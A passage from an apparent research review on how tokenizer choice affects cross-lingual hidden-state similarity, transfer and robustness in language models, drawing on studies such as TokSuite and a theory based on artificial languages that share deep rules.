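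Better tokenizers also produced better models, which could explain the higher agreement. The fair tokenizer let a model process 20% to 48% more text than the starved one for the same number of tokens. To separate the two effects, von Rad and colleagues fitted a regression to 80 checkpoints, predicting agreement from the language's share of the vocabulary and the model's quality. About three quarters of the effect of vocabulary share remained after controlling for quality.

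Part of the explanation may be that the model needs fewer layers to assemble words. If the tokenizer splits German words into fewer pieces, the model can start processing the sentence's meaning in earlier layers. This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that words with more pieces take more layers to assemble, but von Rad and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did find that when they passed the hidden states of intermediate layers directly to the output head, correct answers to factual questions became readable in earlier layers with the fair tokenizer.

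### Agreement without transfer

One might expect a model that represents two languages alike to learn more about one from text in the other. To measure this, von Rad and colleagues compared a bilingual model with a model trained only on the target language, after both had processed the same number of tokens in that language:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{L_{\text{mono}}-L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

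Here $L$ is the loss in bits per byte on the target language, so a positive value means that the second language helped. French gained most from English, German was about neutral, and Arabic and Chinese lost. This order was the same under all four tokenizers. The tokenizers' averages differed little, and a statistical test showed no clear effect of the tokenizer. Agreement can therefore rise substantially while transfer barely changes, which von Rad and colleagues call an alignment-transfer dissociation.

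The transfer score measures the net effect of adding a second language, which can teach the model useful patterns but also competes for the same parameters. A better tokenizer might increase both effects without changing their balance. The study also has only one run per configuration, and all the bilingual models include English.

The two-language tokenizers did increase one kind of sharing for German, French and Arabic, but hardly at all for Chinese. For facts the model knew in both languages, von Rad and colleagues found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language. They switched off one language's neurons, measured how much this hurt the answer in the other language, and divided that by the damage from switching off the other language's own neurons. They subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for unrelated facts. With the 419-language tokenizer, the ratio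 was 0.51 for German, 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. The two-language tokenizers raised it to 0.61, 0.56 and 0.33.

*Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) found something similar in encoders for low-resource languages. It gave translations of a word the same vocabulary entry, so they shared an embedding. After further pretraining, sentences in different languages had more similar representations than with an ordinary shared tokenizer, but benchmark scores were comparable.

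### Languages with the same deep rules

These experiments show where agreement appears, but not why. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on artificial languages that share the same deep structure but differ on the surface.

A sentence in these languages is a tree with four levels of rules. The root is a single symbol, and every symbol expands into two symbols one level down, so the sentence has 16 tokens. Each level has an alphabet of 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible expansions, which the researchers choose at random. No two parents share a pair of symbols, so the two children determine their parent.

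The two languages share the symbols and rules of the upper levels, but each has its own at the lower levels. To produce a sentence and its translation, Doshi and colleagues generate the upper part of the tree once and expand it separately in each language. The number of separate levels controls how distant the languages are.

For data of this kind, an algorithm called belief propagation makes the best possible prediction of the next token. It first works up from the tokens already read, computing how probable each symbol is at levels 1, 2 and 3. It then works down towards the next token, from level 3 to level 0, where it computes the probabilities for the token itself. Doshi and colleagues assume that each step takes one layer, so the network has seven layers. The table follows from their construction and shows whether the belief added at each layer concerns symbols that both languages share.

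| Layer | New belief | One separate level | Two separate levels | Three separate levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upwards, level 1 | shared | separate | separate |
| 2 | Upwards, level 2 | shared | shared | separate |
| 3 | Upwards, level 3 | shared | shared | shared |
| 4 | Downwards, level 3 | shared | shared | shared |
| 5 | Downwards, level 2 | shared | shared | separate |
| 6 | Downwards, level 1 | shared | separate | separate |
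| 7 | Downwards, level 0 | separate | separate | separate |

The theory therefore predicts that the languages' representations become similar in the middle layers, and that this happens in fewer layers when the languages differ more. Even in those layers, the representations should not match perfectly, because the network still carries lower-level information that it needs for its prediction.

Transformers with eight layers, trained on this data, roughly followed the prediction. Similarity between translations was low near the input, highest in the middle and low again near the output. The same pattern appeared when Doshi and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each language, so it did not depend on shared weights. Every sentence had 16 tokens, so differences in length could not have affected the comparison of averaged states. With little training data, similarity was weak at every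 depth. According to the theory, transformers learn the rules from the bottom up, and these had not yet learned the shared ones.

Real languages follow this pattern only roughly. In the models of von Rad and colleagues, agreement also rose and then fell, but for English and German it did not reach 0.90 before layer 10, well past the middle.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity from what they call alignment. Two languages are similar if the same sentences are neighbours in both, but aligned only if the model also stores the shared information in the same directions. To test for alignment, they trained a linear classifier to read a shared symbol from the states of one language and applied it unchanged to the other. This worked only if the model's training data included enough mixed-language sentences. Without them, more data made the two languages similar but never aligned them.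 MEXA, which computes cosine similarity directly between languages, also needs shared directions.

The theory suggests exposing shared content by removing what each layer carries forward from the one before. Doshi and colleagues did this by subtracting the part of each layer that a linear map could predict from the previous layer. In most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this made the hidden states for English more similar to those for Polish and Romanian. No one seems to have tried this on two models with different tokenizers, where it might remove some of the information about how the text was tokenized.

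Changing the tokenizer, like changing the surface language, changes the tokens but not the meaning. By this analogy, two models with different tokenizers should differ most in their first and last layers. But the artificial languages have the same tree, so their tokens match one to one. They therefore leave out the main difficulty, which is that two real tokenizers put boundaries in different places and their tokens can carry different information about the next letter.

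### Different data, same tokenizer

The middle layers of two models can also differ when their tokenizers are identical. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each to test whether a second language changes how a model represents English. The researchers confirmed by comparing file hashes that all the models use the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't cause any difference between them.

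For each pair of an English-only and a bilingual model, they fitted a rotation between the two models' vectors for 3,000 common words. They then tested it on 1,000 other words and phrases by measuring where each lay along 50 contrasts, such as white–red or sacred–secular. To account for chance, they subtracted the average difference between English-only models started from different random seeds.

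The remaining difference was 0.014 for embeddings and 0.386 for hidden states. The hidden-state difference was largest in the middle layers on average, and it persisted when Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the map directly to the hidden states or used an affine map instead. They conclude that two models can have closely matching embeddings and still represent English differently in deeper layers.

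The contrast between embeddings and deeper layers is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because the two are on different scales. English-only models with different seeds differed by 0.11 to 0.15 in embeddings and by 2.3 to 3.2 in hidden states. The second language increased these differences by about 11% in embeddings and 14% in hidden states. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared nearest neighbours, the second language made slightly more difference to the embeddings (0.029) than to the hidden states (0.015). The peak in the middle layers is more reliable, since it remained when they scaled all vectors to the same length.

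The middle layers differ most here, although they were the most similar in the artificial languages. This is because Mukherjee and colleagues gave both models the same English words, so the early layers received the same tokens. In the artificial languages, translations have no tokens in common, so the early layers had no shared input to make their representations similar.

Low neighbour overlap between two models with different tokenizers means little without the overlap for two models that share a tokenizer, because changing only the seed can also leave few neighbours in common. English-only models that differed only in their seed scored 0.77 for the 25 nearest neighbours in hidden states, on a scale where 1 means no neighbours in common. These models had trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, so models trained on more may agree better.

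### How the tokenizer changes behaviour

TokSuite and TokEval provide the best evidence of what a tokenizer alone does to a finished model, but their published results concern outputs, not hidden representations. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues wrote simple questions that most of their models could answer, translated them into five languages, and added typos, missing accents, unusual formatting and other changes. The models lost an average of 24% of their accuracy, ranging from 17% with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 27% with Tekken. Models of three sizes with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, lost 22% to 26%, so size mattered less than the choice of tokenizer.

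TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it did well because it splits a given word more consistently. For example, it does not need separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. But its model also scored lower on the unchanged questions, so it had less accuracy to lose before reaching chance.

Some of these differences arise before the text reaches the model. The average model loses 53% of its accuracy when a question is written in decorative Unicode letters, but the model with XGLM's tokenizer loses only 11%. That tokenizer converts many such letters to plain ones before splitting the text. When it does, the model receives the same tokens as for the ordinary question, so its robustness is not evidence about its layers.

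Lopardo and colleagues found that the TokSuite models' average scores on standard benchmarks differed by 4.5 percentage points, though their scores on one test of analogies ranged from 36% to 82%. Meister and colleagues compared 54 tokenizers and found that the choice of tokenizer changed bits per byte more than the choice of random seed did in all 31 languages they studied. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 came first in at least one.

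Much of the difference in loss may have little to do with what the models know. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts:

$$-\log p(y^*\mid x)=-\log P(F\mid x)-\log P(c^*\mid F,x)-\log p(y^*\mid c^*,F,x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the text of the correct answer, $c^*$ the correct option, and $F$ the event that the model answers with one of the options. The first part is the loss from answering in the expected form, the second from choosing the correct option, and the third from wording that choice. Across 49 models from TokSuite and TokEval, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy.

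### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published a comparison of hidden states across the TokSuite or TokEval models, which would be the most direct test of whether representations stay similar when the tokenizer changes. In the closest work, Dang and colleagues (2025) compared mT5, which uses subword tokens, with ByT5, a related model that uses bytes. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, they found that ByT5 needed more layers to encode information about the structure of words.

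A good test would pair hidden states at shared token boundaries and separately score the stretches of text that the tokenizers split differently. It would compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, since a tokenizer can shift the depth at which a representation appears. It would also need two baselines. The first would be models with the same tokenizer and different seeds, which would show how much agreement to expect at best. Meister and colleagues have already trained such models for five tokenizers. The second would be untrained models, since Usama and Chang found higher similarity before training than after.

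Comparing TokSuite's models needs particular care because they share their starting weights. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and gave each token a single random starting vector. The token [dog] therefore began with the same embedding in every model that has it, and the inner layers also began with the same weights. Before training, two of these models would have identical hidden states, and therefore perfect similarity, on any text that their tokenizers split in the same way.

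Training may not remove all the effects of the shared starting values. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that the embeddings of the most frequent words lose all trace of their random starting values, while those of rarer words keep some of the original relations. Two TokSuite models could therefore agree on rare words simply because they started with the same vectors. To rule this out, a researcher would have to retrain some of the models from different starting weights. The shared start can also be useful. If the models still use similar coordinates, as they may, a researcher could compare their hidden states directly as well as through a fitted map. Success without a map would not carry over to models with unrelated starting weights.

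Using the public checkpoints from von Rad and colleagues would avoid the problem of vocabulary size, but they include no repeated runs to serve as a baseline. They could also be used to test whether the tokenizer mainly changes how early a model forms a representation. If it does, then on German text, layer 13 of the English–German model with the 419-language tokenizer should be most similar to about layer 10 of the model with the two-language tokenizer.
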